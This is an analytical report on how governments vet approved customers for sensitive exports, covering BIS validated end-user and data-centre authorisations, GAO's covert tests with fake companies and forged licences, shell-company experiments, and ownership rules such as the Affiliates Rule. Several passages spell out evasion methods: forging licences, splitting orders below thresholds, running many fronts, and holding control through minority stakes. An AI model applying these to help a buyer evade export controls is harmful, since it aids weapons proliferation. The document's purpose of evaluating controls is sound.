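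Before the first shipment to a validated end-user (VEU), the seller must get a written certification from the VEU about how it will use the goods. The seller must also tell the VEU in writing which goods it is sending under the authorisation, so that the VEU can't later say it didn't know special conditions applied. Companies that forward US goods to a VEU from a third country report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every February, giving the recipients, destinations, quantities and values for the previous year.

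These reports cover deliveries, and a General VEU does not have to regularly tell BIS how it used the goods. Officials have to ask for its records or visit the site to find out. A machine could therefore be delivered to the right address and then used to make missile parts, and all the annual reports would still be accurate.

A VEU that wants to receive a new item needs the committee's unanimous approval again. BIS can also suspend or revoke an authorisation for one item or site and leave the rest in place. If BIS stops requiring a licence for an item, the VEU conditions on it lapse, even for goods the customer received while those conditions were in force. The customer is still responsible for any earlier violations.

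After almost 19 years, the VEU programme has five participants, all carrying the names of large American companies. Other companies have been on the list and left it, but the current membership suggests that the unanimity rule mostly helps applicants about whom the four departments already have few doubts. The VEU record is therefore a poor test of whether a committee can judge which unfamiliar applicants are trustworthy.

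### Approval for data centres

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres in September 2024. The older rules were written for customers who use what they buy, such as a factory with a machine tool, whereas a data centre buys chips for other people to use.

A data centre almost anywhere could apply, except in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Once BIS had approved it, exporters could send it chips without a licence if the shipment matched the items, name and address in its entry, as Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains. BIS said it might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers. It also wanted the host government to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The new authorisation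 thus combined a promise between governments, as in nuclear trade, with the VEU programme's scrutiny of a single company.

According to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, a data centre could not transfer the chips to anyone else in the same country under the authorisation, and could move them only to another of its own approved sites. The regulations also require data centres to report twice a year on what they have in stock and when they received it, which BIS does not require of factories.

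In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS split data-centre approval into two categories, universal VEUs (UVEUs) and national VEUs (NVEUs). The conditions referred to a list of favoured countries, including the United States and close allies, and measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's rating for chips.

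| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | A favoured country | Any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo |
| What one approval covers | Data centres in many countries | Data centres in one country |
| Limit on computing power | At most 25% outside the favoured countries and 7% in any one of the others; US companies must keep at least half at home | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 |
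| Customers | No regular list for BIS | A list with the application and every six months |
| Keeping track of chips | 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries | A way to verify that chips have not left the approved country |

A UVEU's approval attached mainly to the company. The company could build in a new country as long as it told BIS 180 days before shipping chips to the site and stayed within the percentage limits. This suited the large cloud companies, which could not easily run a global business if they had to wait for a committee to approve every new location. The percentage limits also reduced the damage from a mistake about any one country, because most of a company's computing power would be elsewhere.

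NVEUs faced closer monitoring. The cap for 2027 corresponds to about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so an NVEU could still be very large, but it had to submit a new application for each additional country. BIS suggested checking the location of an NVEU's chips by timing their replies to nearby secure servers. A signal takes longer to travel farther, so a chip that replies quickly must be close by. This method can show that a chip is still in the right part of the world, but not who is using it.

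BIS set conditions on ownership and security for both categories. A VEU, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules single out. A VEU also had to report investors and lenders from arms-embargoed countries, with an exception for very small stakes in some listed companies. An outside assessor had to certify its cybersecurity every year, and BIS prohibited windows in its server rooms.

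Nobody ever had to meet these conditions. Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department, under President Trump, announced that it had told its officials not to enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations, and a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it formally. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. In the official notice, BIS said it had never enforced the rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

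BIS appears never to have approved a data centre under any of these schemes. The May 2026 supplement lists all five companies as General VEUs and includes no data centres, more than 19 months after data centres could first apply. This isn't quite proof, because a UVEU or NVEU could use its approval letter before BIS published its entry. The government had also created codes for their shipments, C76 and C77, which *New BIS License Types* (2025) announced to exporters. The data centre rules are therefore a useful, detailed record of what officials thought they would need to check, but they provide no evidence about whether the checks would have worked.

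### The same buyer under each rule

A hypothetical engineering company in Pune, India, has a real factory, 15 years of accounts and a clean record. Two years ago it borrowed heavily from a lender in Dubai that secretly acts for a weapons institute in a country under a US arms embargo. The loan agreement lets the lender place its own people in the company's engineering office. The company's managers don't know who is behind the lender.

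The company first orders a pump for one of India's safeguarded reactors. Under Part 1 of the NSG guidelines, the supplier's government would check for assurances from New Delhi, safeguards at the reactor and proper physical protection, and would find all three. The pump would go to the reactor and stay there, but the lender's people could meanwhile copy the drawings. That would be a serious problem, but the IAEA inspectors' accounts would not show it, because they track nuclear material and none would be missing.

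Next the company wants a precision machine tool. Under Part 2, it would truthfully state what it planned to make and where it would install the tool. Officials could check the address and confirm that no other NSG member had ever refused the company. They could find the loan if they investigated further under their national law, but the end-user statement would give them no reason to do so.

An American firm that wanted to advise the company on nuclear work would need specific authorisation under Part 810, because India is not on the list of approved destinations. This gives the Energy Department and the agencies it consults a chance to study the company. If the same company were in Vietnam, which is on the list, and the work were of a generally authorised kind, the US government would not have to approve the company as a recipient, even though the lender would be just as dangerous.

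If the company applied to become a General VEU, officials would examine it more closely than under any of the nuclear rules. They would ask about its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its business with armed forces and its relationships with foreign companies. But a lender is not an owner, and the required information does not mention debts. If one of the four departments knew about the lender from intelligence, it could vote no. Otherwise the company would probably pass, and its machines would stay in Pune as promised.

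Now suppose the company decides to build a data centre. To apply for NVEU status, it would have had to report any debts to entities headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. Only this rule directly covers the kind of tie the company has. But the lender is headquartered in Dubai, so the managers could truthfully have reported no such debts. The NVEU rules also called for a broader review of foreign control, which might have led officials to ask who was behind the lender. The company's customer lists would have helped them find suspicious users of the data centre, but not a suspicious creditor.

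The company might also have rented chips from a UVEU with a data centre in Mumbai. BIS would have vetted the cloud provider thoroughly, including the data centre's windows, but the provider would have been responsible for checking the company from Pune. Since UVEUs did not have to send BIS regular lists of their customers, officials would probably have learned the company's name only if the provider reported a problem or if they asked to see the provider's records.

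## Front companies

A front company presents itself as the customer while acting for a hidden party. At least one person at the company knows who that party is, unlike the managers of the company in Pune, who did not know who was behind their lender. Whoever fills in the front company's application intends to keep the hidden party out of the file.

Several legitimate kinds of business look much like a front company from outside. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, explains that a shell company can own property and hold a bank account but has no employees who make a product or provide a service, and that most shell companies serve legal purposes. A front can be a shell, but it can also be a machine shop with forty workers and real orders, which is much harder to spot. A broker arranges sales between other parties, and a distributor buys goods to resell them. Both stand between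 the manufacturer and the end user, as a front does, but an honest broker or distributor discloses that role, and the seller can then ask who the end user is. A distributor that lies in reply becomes a front for that sale, even if the rest of its business is honest.

A company is a front because of its relationship with someone who doesn't appear in its papers. An official at a desk can confirm that the company is registered, that its address exists, and that neither its name nor its directors' names match a denial list. With more effort, the official may find out whether another government has refused it before. These checks catch companies that don't exist and buyers who are already notorious, but they can't show who controls the company, because that information comes from the applicant, either directly or through a public register.

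Much of the public evidence on how well such checks work comes from the US government's tests of its own controls. GAO, the congressional auditor, has set up fake companies and, once, a fake federal agency to pose as customers.

### A paper check and a site visit

Hospitals and construction firms use radioactive sources in some of their equipment. In the United States, they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from one of the many states that issue licences in its place. Each licence allows the holder to make repeated purchases up to a limit, so the list of licence holders resembles a list of approved customers. The main fear is that someone will use the sources in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

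*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how GAO tested this system. In late 2006, investigators incorporated two companies under invented names. One was in a state where the NRC issued licences, and the other was in a state that issued its own. Neither company had an office or any storage equipment. In February 2007, the investigators posted almost identical applications to the two regulators, asking to buy machines containing small sealed sources.

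The NRC's examiner phoned nine days later with corrections. One required the company to certify, as a security precaution, that the machines would return to its office before going to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction sites, but the investigators faxed the promise anyway. The licence came about four weeks after they had applied. According to PBS (2007), when an NRC employee asked to speak to the applicant's boss, the investigator put the call on hold for two minutes and then pretended to be the boss.

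The state's examiner called after ten days, also with corrections, and said she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a licence. Neither existed, so GAO withdrew the application. An NRC commissioner later named the state as Maryland.

Maryland required a visit to every new applicant, and nothing suggests that its examiner was better at reading applications. The NRC's guidance listed a visit as one of 12 possible screening steps, along with an internet search and a call to confirm that the company was registered. An examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip all of them. This made little sense, because those steps were the most likely way for an examiner to become suspicious. The call about registration would not have helped, since GAO really had registered the company.

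The two applications are a very small sample, and because GAO withdrew, nobody knows how the examiner would have judged a rented office. Still, the comparison matters for approval schemes that don't require a visit to every applicant, such as the VEU programme.

The licence also failed to limit how much the fake company could order. It covered only a small quantity of material, so the investigators altered it to remove the limit and sent copies to two suppliers, both of which agreed to sell. PBS reports that the real licence allowed five gauges and that the investigators ordered 45. One supplier offered them twice as many machines as they had asked for, with a volume discount. A representative of one supplier told GAO that it looked at the licences customers faxed but did not check them with the NRC.

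### Empty rooms

The NRC suspended this kind of licensing as soon as it learned of the test, and issued new screening criteria within two weeks. It later required a visit to every applicant its staff did not know, and told examiners to stop assuming that applicants were acting in good faith.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of the new rules. In 2015, investigators set up three fictitious companies, two in states that issued their own licences and one in a state where the NRC issued them. This time they rented premises for each company and applied for a more dangerous source. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The investigators asked for a category 3 source, which can permanently injure someone who handles it for some hours, and chose one just below the threshold for category 2.

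The NRC and one of the states refused. Woodward's *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (2017) lists what gave the companies away: the sites looked undeveloped and had no proper safety or security equipment, the officials could not verify references or work history, and the investigators struggled with specific questions. At the third company, the official accepted general answers and repeated assurances that the business took safety seriously, then handed over the licence at the end of the visit. That state later found that its reviewer had not followed all of the state's procedures, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

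The NRC itself seemed to have improved since 2007, though the evidence is only one application each time. "We designed our test to fail the prelicensing state visit," GAO wrote, in a passage quoted by ASIS, and its investigators left the rented rooms empty. Two of the three officials noticed, but that is weak evidence of how a visit would go at a front with furniture, the right equipment and a manager who had rehearsed. A foreign intelligence service could afford all of that, but it would have to spend the money and send someone to meet an official face to face, neither of which was necessary for an application by post.

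In 2019, the NRC updated its guidance again. Regulators must now visit every unknown applicant in person and ask how it will keep the material secure. GAO accepted this as a fix for that part of the problem. GAO's next covert test didn't involve any visits, so it doesn't show whether the new guidance works.

### Forged approvals

In the third test, which began in 2020, the investigators bypassed the regulator. They created five shell companies with websites and forged licences for them, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American vendors accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped category 3 sources. The investigators refused both deliveries, so the material went back to the sellers.

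Vendors must check a buyer's licence with the regulator, or in its verification system, before selling category 1 or 2 quantities, but for category 3 a copy of the licence is enough. A buyer can therefore get around the stricter rule by making several category 3 purchases from different vendors that add up to a category 2 quantity. Each vendor would see only its own sale, and the national tracking system doesn't cover category 3.

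A third order failed because a foreign vendor contacted the state regulator about the licence, although American rules did not require it to and it stood to lose the sale. The regulator recognised the forgery, which two vendors had missed when they examined the document, and called the FBI, which then contacted GAO.

GAO asked the NRC to make such inquiries compulsory immediately. The NRC agreed with the idea but wanted to use its normal rule-making process because it saw no basis for an emergency order. The draft rule failed in March 2024, when the commissioners split two to two. GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026. Work on licences that are harder to forge is also behind schedule and is now expected to finish in early 2027.

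The NRC has some grounds for its reluctance. It argued that GAO looked at the consequences of a dirty bomb without asking how likely an attack was, what attackers could do and what protection already existed. The one recent plot that GAO describes involved a technician in Arizona who stole devices from his own workplace in 2019, and no customer check would have stopped him. The two agencies also measure harm differently. The NRC counts prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO includes economic damage as well, and cites an accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. In the earlier calculation, this is a disagreement about *H*, the harm from serving a hostile customer. But the proposed remedy takes only a phone call per sale, so *H* would not have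 to be very large to justify it.

When customers present their own approval documents, the approvals are reliable only if sellers routinely check them. BIS avoids part of this problem by publishing the names and addresses of VEUs in its regulations, where any exporter can look them up. The seller still has to verify that the person placing the order represents the listed company.

### A fake federal agency

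More than 8,600 police forces and other law enforcement agencies take part in a Pentagon programme that gives them surplus equipment, some of it too sensitive for the public. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes how investigators joined the programme by posing as a federal agency that did not exist.

The investigators e-mailed an application in late 2016 for an agency with an invented name, staff and location. Officials asked them to revise some details and told them that approval would follow. The officials also asked which statute gave the agency its authority, and the investigators sent a made-up provision of the US Code. Nobody telephoned or visited the agency. Once approved, the investigators requested more than 100 items together worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles and simulated rifles, and the requests were approved in less than a week. They collected everything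 from three warehouses, two of which did not check the collector's identification. One warehouse also handed over 51 infrared illuminators instead of 48.

This should have been an easy case. According to GAO, the programme had only 25 participating federal agencies as of April 2017. Officials asked a sensible question about the statute, but they relied on what the applicant sent them and did not check the false answer against the US Code, which is public. The hidden owner of a foreign company would have been harder to discover.

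The repairs seem to have worked. Each federal agency must now sign an agreement with the programme and have a coordinator whom a senior executive appoints in writing. The inspector general of the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the programme, carried out seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the new controls effective. That is a small number, and the agency was testing its own programme. But the programme can now confirm an application with somebody other than the applicant, which is a good reason to expect improvement. This is harder to do with companies than with federal agencies, because a government can find out who runs its own departments, but a new private company may have no higher body that can vouch for it.

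### Sellers who only have to ask

No official checks the first buyer of some sensitive goods. In 2009, American manufacturers could legally sell many export-controlled items inside the United States without having to check the customer, unless they knew or had reason to know that the customer meant to export the items or represented a foreign government. In *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee what a fake company could get under those rules.

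GAO presented 12 cases. Its investigators bought ten of the items, borrowed a military radio from a distributor who hoped they would sell it, and did not buy one instrument because it cost more than $7,500. The purchases included a high-voltage switch for medical machines that can also set off a nuclear weapon, and a sensor suitable for guided bombs. GAO then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggling, and the parcels passed through US customs unopened. The cases illustrate what was possible but do not give a success rate, because GAO chose items that it knew foreign buyers wanted.

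Many sellers ran their own checks, which had the same weakness as the regulators' checks. Several asked the buyer to certify the end use, and the investigators submitted false certifications. The seller of a used F-16 engine computer searched public records for the fictitious buyer and found nothing suspicious. A body-armour dealer noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed, so it rang the credit card company, which confirmed only that the card was valid.

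The night-vision case is the most relevant to approved-customer lists. The distributor sold only to the military and law enforcement, which was in effect a private list. But it also signed up dealers, and it accepted the investigators' fake company as one. They could then have ordered in quantity without meeting the rule for users. If an approved-customer list admits resellers under separate rules, front companies will naturally apply as resellers, so officials need to vet resellers at least as strictly as end users.

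Real buyers had already used similar methods. Kutz describes two people who arranged to buy the same type of high-voltage switch and export the switches to Pakistan, after falsely saying they were for medical use. One was sentenced to three years in prison in 2005. In another case, prosecutors alleged in 2008 that a group had bought tilt sensors from an American manufacturer in 2007 and sent them through several countries to Iran. The same manufacturer sold a tilt sensor to GAO's fake company in February 2009. Its representative told GAO that the order had raised none of the warning signs published by the Commerce Department, and GAO agreed.

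Investigators have had more success when they took part in the trade themselves. US immigration and customs agents used their own undercover company to catch a man who was trying to send the bomb-grade sensors to China. He had the same difficulty finding out who was behind his supplier that suppliers have with buyers.

### Companies with no traceable owner

A front is more useful if nobody can trace it to the person who controls it. International rules require authorities to be able to find the beneficial owner of any company, and in practice this depends mostly on the firms that set companies up for clients. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether those firms ask clients to identify themselves.

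Researchers posing as 21 consultants sent 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what identity documents they would need. They used several versions of the e-mail, assigned at random. In the standard version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions each changed one thing, for instance by suggesting a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, or by mentioning the rules.

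Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. The researchers used these results to calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking about identity. The count was about 12 outside the United States. It was more than 25 in offshore financial centres but only about 10 in rich OECD countries, which had done much to write the rules.

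Obvious danger signs made less difference than they should have. In the international sample, 8.7 percent of standard e-mails led to an offer that didn't require identification, compared with 8.9 percent of those that hinted at corruption and 5.4 percent of those that hinted at terrorism. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that mentioning international law had no significant effect overall, but *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) found that firms in tax havens did respond to it.

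The effect of offering extra money is harder to interpret than the researchers' summary suggests. The share of approaches in which firms demanded certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but the share in which they offered a company without requiring any documents also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent. The money may have tempted some firms and made others wary.

The experiment measured offers made by e-mail, so some firms might have asked for a passport later, before completing a sale. But when the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had ignored them, the vast majority ignored that too, which suggests that their silence was usually not a sign of caution.

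A decade of reform doesn't seem to have improved compliance. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, report a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. Firms offered a company without identification in 10 percent of cases, up from 8.7 percent across the whole first round, and fully followed the rules in 5.6 percent, down from 9.7. The researchers warn that the two pools of firms differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

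The main reform in those years was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. Owners had to declare themselves but did not have to provide proof. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An official who looks up an applicant in such a register finds the applicant's own claims repeated, and may mistake them for confirmation.

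Hidden ownership of this kind has mattered in arms cases. *Global Shell Games* recounts that in December 2009, authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information about who controlled the company.

### Twenty applications

All these tests concern the chance that a single front gets through. A determined buyer can set up several. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each front has a 10 percent chance of approval and that 20 of them apply independently. Officials refuse all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

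1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent.

A vetting process that stops nine fronts out of ten would probably fail against anyone willing to keep trying, because seven applications are enough to make success more likely than not. To keep the overall risk from 20 fronts below 5 percent, officials would have to reduce each one's chance of approval to about 0.26 percent, or one in 390. Applicants can make many more than 20 attempts where applying costs almost nothing, as may be the case with fraudulent accounts for AI models.

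The fronts' chances of being caught may well not be independent. The fronts have the same hidden owner, who probably builds them in similar ways, and officials check each one with the same method. In an extreme case, that method might have a 10 percent chance of missing all of the owner's fronts and a 90 percent chance of catching them all. The risk of at least one front being approved would then be only 10 percent, however many applied, but if one of the 20 got onto the list, they all would.

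Shared ownership data would create a more useful connection between the fronts, because refusing one could help officials refuse the others. If the 20 fronts apply one after another and each refusal has a 50 percent chance of exposing their common owner, the chance that any of them gets in drops from 88 percent to about 18 percent, assuming officials refuse every later front once they know the owner. Even if each refusal has only a 20 percent chance of exposing the owner, the chance drops to about 36 percent. Officials could also withdraw any approval they had already given to the same owner.

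GAO's 2015 test approximated a system in which regulators don't share data. In May, two regulators visited fake companies and found them inadequate. In August, a third regulator licensed another company with the same secret owner. The companies had different names and staff, so sharing the names of suspicious applicants would not have helped. The no-undercut policy in nuclear trade has the same weakness. Regulators might have connected the companies through a shared record of owners, but only if it listed the real owner.

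That condition is hard to meet while registers accept whatever owners declare. At the rate Findley and colleagues found in 2020 and 2021, someone would need to send about 200 e-mails to get offers for 20 companies with no traceable owner. Ownership data of that quality would expose only careless buyers, unless officials verified the declarations or compared other evidence, such as who had paid for each company.

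Site visits reduce the number of applications a buyer can submit through front companies, as well as each application's chance of approval. A buyer can easily submit 20 applications by post. If officials insist on seeing the premises, the buyer needs 20 addresses with suitable equipment, and enough people to run them that no official meets the same manager twice.

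## Subsidiaries and ownership tests

A front company hides who is behind it, whereas a subsidiary often shares its parent's name, and anyone can find the connection in an annual report. Officials still need a test for deciding when that connection matters.

An ownership test counts shares. A control test depends on who can decide what the company does, for instance by appointing its directors, regardless of who owns the shares. A headquarters test depends on where the company, or the company at the top of its chain of owners, has its head office. The tests can give different results for the same company. The lender behind the engineering company in Pune owned no shares, so an ownership test would miss it, and a headquarters test would place the company in India. Only a control test might detect the lender's right to put its own people in the engineering office.

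Governments like to count shares because two officials with the same documents will get the same number. But they are worried about whether somebody can order the company to hand over the goods, and a test of control comes closer to measuring that. Control takes judgement to establish, and the documents that would settle it, such as shareholder agreements, are usually private.

### Opposite gaps

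Under a denial list, a subsidiary that isn't on the list can usually buy what its listed parent can't. BIS advises that restrictions on a listed company do not in themselves apply to subsidiaries, sister companies or parents that are legally separate from it. They do apply to a branch office, because it is legally part of the listed company. A subsidiary that buys on the listed company's behalf is probably breaking the law, but the exporter has to find out what the subsidiary plans to do with the goods.

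Under an approved-customer list, an unlisted subsidiary can't buy, even if its parent can. Leaving a subsidiary off the list therefore does less damage than leaving one off a denial list, as long as approval doesn't extend to unvetted affiliates.

An approved company may give unapproved companies in its group access to the technology. Companies in a group often share a computer network, lend each other staff and send each other work, none of which looks like a sale. An engineer at a bank's Dublin subsidiary might ask a colleague at the approved parent in New York to run a few queries on an AI model without realising that the request crosses a legal boundary.

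A foreign parent is harder to deal with because it has a right to give the approved company instructions. It can usually choose the company's directors and ask for reports on its activities. If a list is open to "US institutions", an American subsidiary of a foreign bank might well qualify, since it has its own charter and staff and perhaps critical systems to defend. Officials who vetted only the subsidiary would learn little about the people who can replace its management.

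### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's best-known attempt to look beyond a customer's name is the Affiliates Rule, which it wrote because listed companies were setting up new subsidiaries to get around the Entity List. Kharon, which sells research on corporate ownership, found that the Chinese chip designer Biren had subsidiaries formed after BIS listed the parent company, and the listing did not cover them.

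BIS published the rule in the Federal Register (2025) and put it into effect on 29 September. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they owned a stake of 50 percent or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which had long used it for financial sanctions. The rule also covered foreign branches. Before then, exporters could supply a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had listed the office too or they had information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

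If a subsidiary's listed owners faced different restrictions, the strictest set applied to the whole subsidiary. The restrictions on an owner with a 1 percent stake could therefore apply to a company in which another listed owner, under milder restrictions, held 49 percent. The End-User Review Committee could exempt particular affiliates, and it could list a company below the threshold if it had specific evidence against that company.

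The rule was in force for six weeks. Mondaq reports that the administration agreed to suspend it as part of a trade deal with China announced on 1 November 2025. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November. A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It has not yet considered public comments on the rule, but says it will do so in future rulemakings.

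Even during those six weeks, the rule had no effect on some affiliates, because BIS had issued a temporary licence for most joint ventures with American or allied companies and for shipments to a group of mostly allied countries. The licence was due to run until about the end of November. There is therefore almost no record of how the rule works in practice, and arguments about it rest on its text and on estimates.

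### Working through ownership chains

A reader can apply the text step by step, starting with the companies on the list and adding every foreign company in which they together hold at least 50 percent. The added companies are then treated as if they were on the list, and the reader adds any company in which the enlarged group holds at least 50 percent. This step repeats until there are no companies left to add.

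This is different from working out the listed companies' economic share, meaning the part of the profits that would eventually reach them. For that, multiply the percentages along each chain of ownership and add up the chains. The two methods can give very different answers:

| Ownership | Listed owners' economic share of the customer | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies own 25% each | 50% | Yes |
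| A listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the customer | 25% | Yes |
| Listed companies own 35% and 15% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the customer | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer, and 40% of the customer directly | 69.4% | Probably not |
| A listed company owns 49% and can appoint the board | 49% | No, but it is a warning sign |

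BIS adds the owners' stakes together, so two listed owners with 25 percent each count as 50 percent, even if they aren't working together. Kharon gives an example in which the two owners are on different BIS lists, and the result is the same.

If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the customer, the customer is covered, even though the listed company's economic share is only 25 percent. The holding company meets the 50 percent threshold, so its own stake in the customer counts in full. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses the same example to explain its rule. BIS applies the same reasoning in its own example, which has listed owners with 35 and 15 percent at the top of the chain. There is no limit on the number of links. After five links of 50 percent each, the company at the bottom would still face the same restrictions, although the listed company would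 receive only about 3 percent of its profits.

In the fourth case, by contrast, the listed company's economic share is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694, but it owns only 49 percent of the holding company, one point short of the threshold. The holding company's 60 percent stake is therefore not counted, and only the 40 percent that the listed company holds directly is. The law firm Davis Polk, which gives this example, says that OFAC would not treat a company owned this way as blocked. BIS hasn't explicitly said the same about its own rule, but it did say that it was adopting the Treasury's standard, so the firm expects a similar answer.

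The step-by-step method can restrict a company at 25 percent and leave one alone at 69, which makes more sense if the concern is who can give the customer instructions rather than who receives its profits. Whoever runs the holding company votes all of its shares in the customer, however the dividends are later divided. On that view, the method is right to count a stake in full once its holder is under a listed company's influence. Its weakness is the assumption that influence begins at exactly 50 percent. A shareholder with half the votes can block decisions but may be unable to force any through, while one with 49 percent will usually get their way if the other shareholders are scattered and passive.

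The last row is the clearest failure, because the power to appoint the board is control by almost any definition. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's summary of BIS's guidance, confirms that the rule does not cover companies that listed parties control but own less than 50 percent of. BIS treats a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a red flag, which means the exporter should look more closely before shipping, but the sale can go ahead if nothing more turns up. A listed company could keep control of a useful subsidiary by selling 1 or 2 percent of the shares to a friendly investor and writing its own powers into a shareholder agreement.

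It could also transfer the shares within a family. Kharon describes a businessman whom BIS had listed. According to British company records, he later transferred several companies to a woman whom social media posts identify as his daughter. Two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, he transferred another company to the same woman and a close associate as joint owners, reducing his recorded share from 100 percent to zero. People also give companies to their children for ordinary reasons, and the records would not show whether he still had a say in running them.

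### The company at the top

American chip rules mostly use a headquarters test. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which tightened the rules for data centres in November 2026, uses the same wording to define which data-centre customers trigger a licence requirement.

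The ultimate-parent test covers a company based on where its ultimate parent has its head office, whether or not either is on a list. A Chinese group can't avoid it by setting up new companies in Singapore, because each will have the same parent in Beijing. BIS needs no evidence against the group and doesn't have to publish anything. But the test also treats a military contractor and a maker of video games alike if both have their head offices in Shenzhen.

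The test also depends on there being a parent company. If three people living in Beijing own a Singapore company in their own names, then, read literally, the test places the top of the chain in Singapore. A joint venture owned equally by two companies has two possible parents, perhaps in different countries. For the 49 percent owner who appoints the board, an official has to decide whether "parent" means the largest shareholder or the one in charge, and so still has to deal with the problem of control. BIS appears to recognise the difficulty. Under the November rule, data centres and chip sellers must look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the countries of concern, which goes further than finding the address of a head office.

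The same rule also uses the ownership test to exempt buyers. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the seller reports the transactions. This approval extends to subsidiaries, so an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia qualifies because of who owns it, and BIS does not have to vet it by name.

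Joining two ownership tests with "or" makes a restriction stricter but an exemption easier to qualify for. Under the restriction on China, either a Chinese head office or a Chinese parent is enough to require a licence. The exemption, as worded in BIS's summary, would by itself admit a company with headquarters in California and a parent in Beijing. The separate restriction on companies with Chinese parents should still cover that company. But a list of approved customers may have no such second rule, so its drafters would do better to require both an acceptable head office and an acceptable parent.

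### Inspur

The Chinese server maker Inspur is an example of a government listing a parent company before the rest of its group. BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List on 2 March 2023, as one of 37 organisations in its *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). Inspur was then the world's third-largest supplier of data-centre servers. The listing did not automatically apply to a subsidiary that handled much of its business, which was traded on a Chinese stock exchange and had nearly $10 billion in sales in 2021.

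American suppliers were unsure what to do. Investors asked executives of the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia about Inspur at a conference, and AMD said it was seeking clarification, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur* (2023), a reprint of a Reuters story. The Commerce Department said it was reviewing the entry. Within days, Leonard and King's *US Races to Close Loophole in Ban on China Tech Firm Inspur* (2023) reported that the department aimed to restrict the group's dozens of affiliates within weeks.

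Two years later, on 25 March 2025, the department listed six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military (Reuters, *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*). The gap stayed open until then, but the dates don't show how much was sold through it. Throughout that period, other rules restricted sales of the most advanced chips to any buyer in China.

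The Affiliates Rule might not have closed the gap immediately. A parent can control a publicly traded subsidiary while owning well under half of it. If Inspur Group and other companies on the Entity List had together held less than 50 percent of the subsidiary, it would have stayed outside the rule, and exporters would have had a red flag to resolve instead of a licence requirement.

Inspur also had an American subsidiary, which it renamed Aivres after the 2023 listing, according to a September 2026 news report summarised in OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). The report said Aivres kept acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and servers and exporting them through Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies, some with military links, got access to them. Federal investigations accompanied the report and may have resulted from it. The OECD summary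 is short and machine-written, and it gives no quantities.

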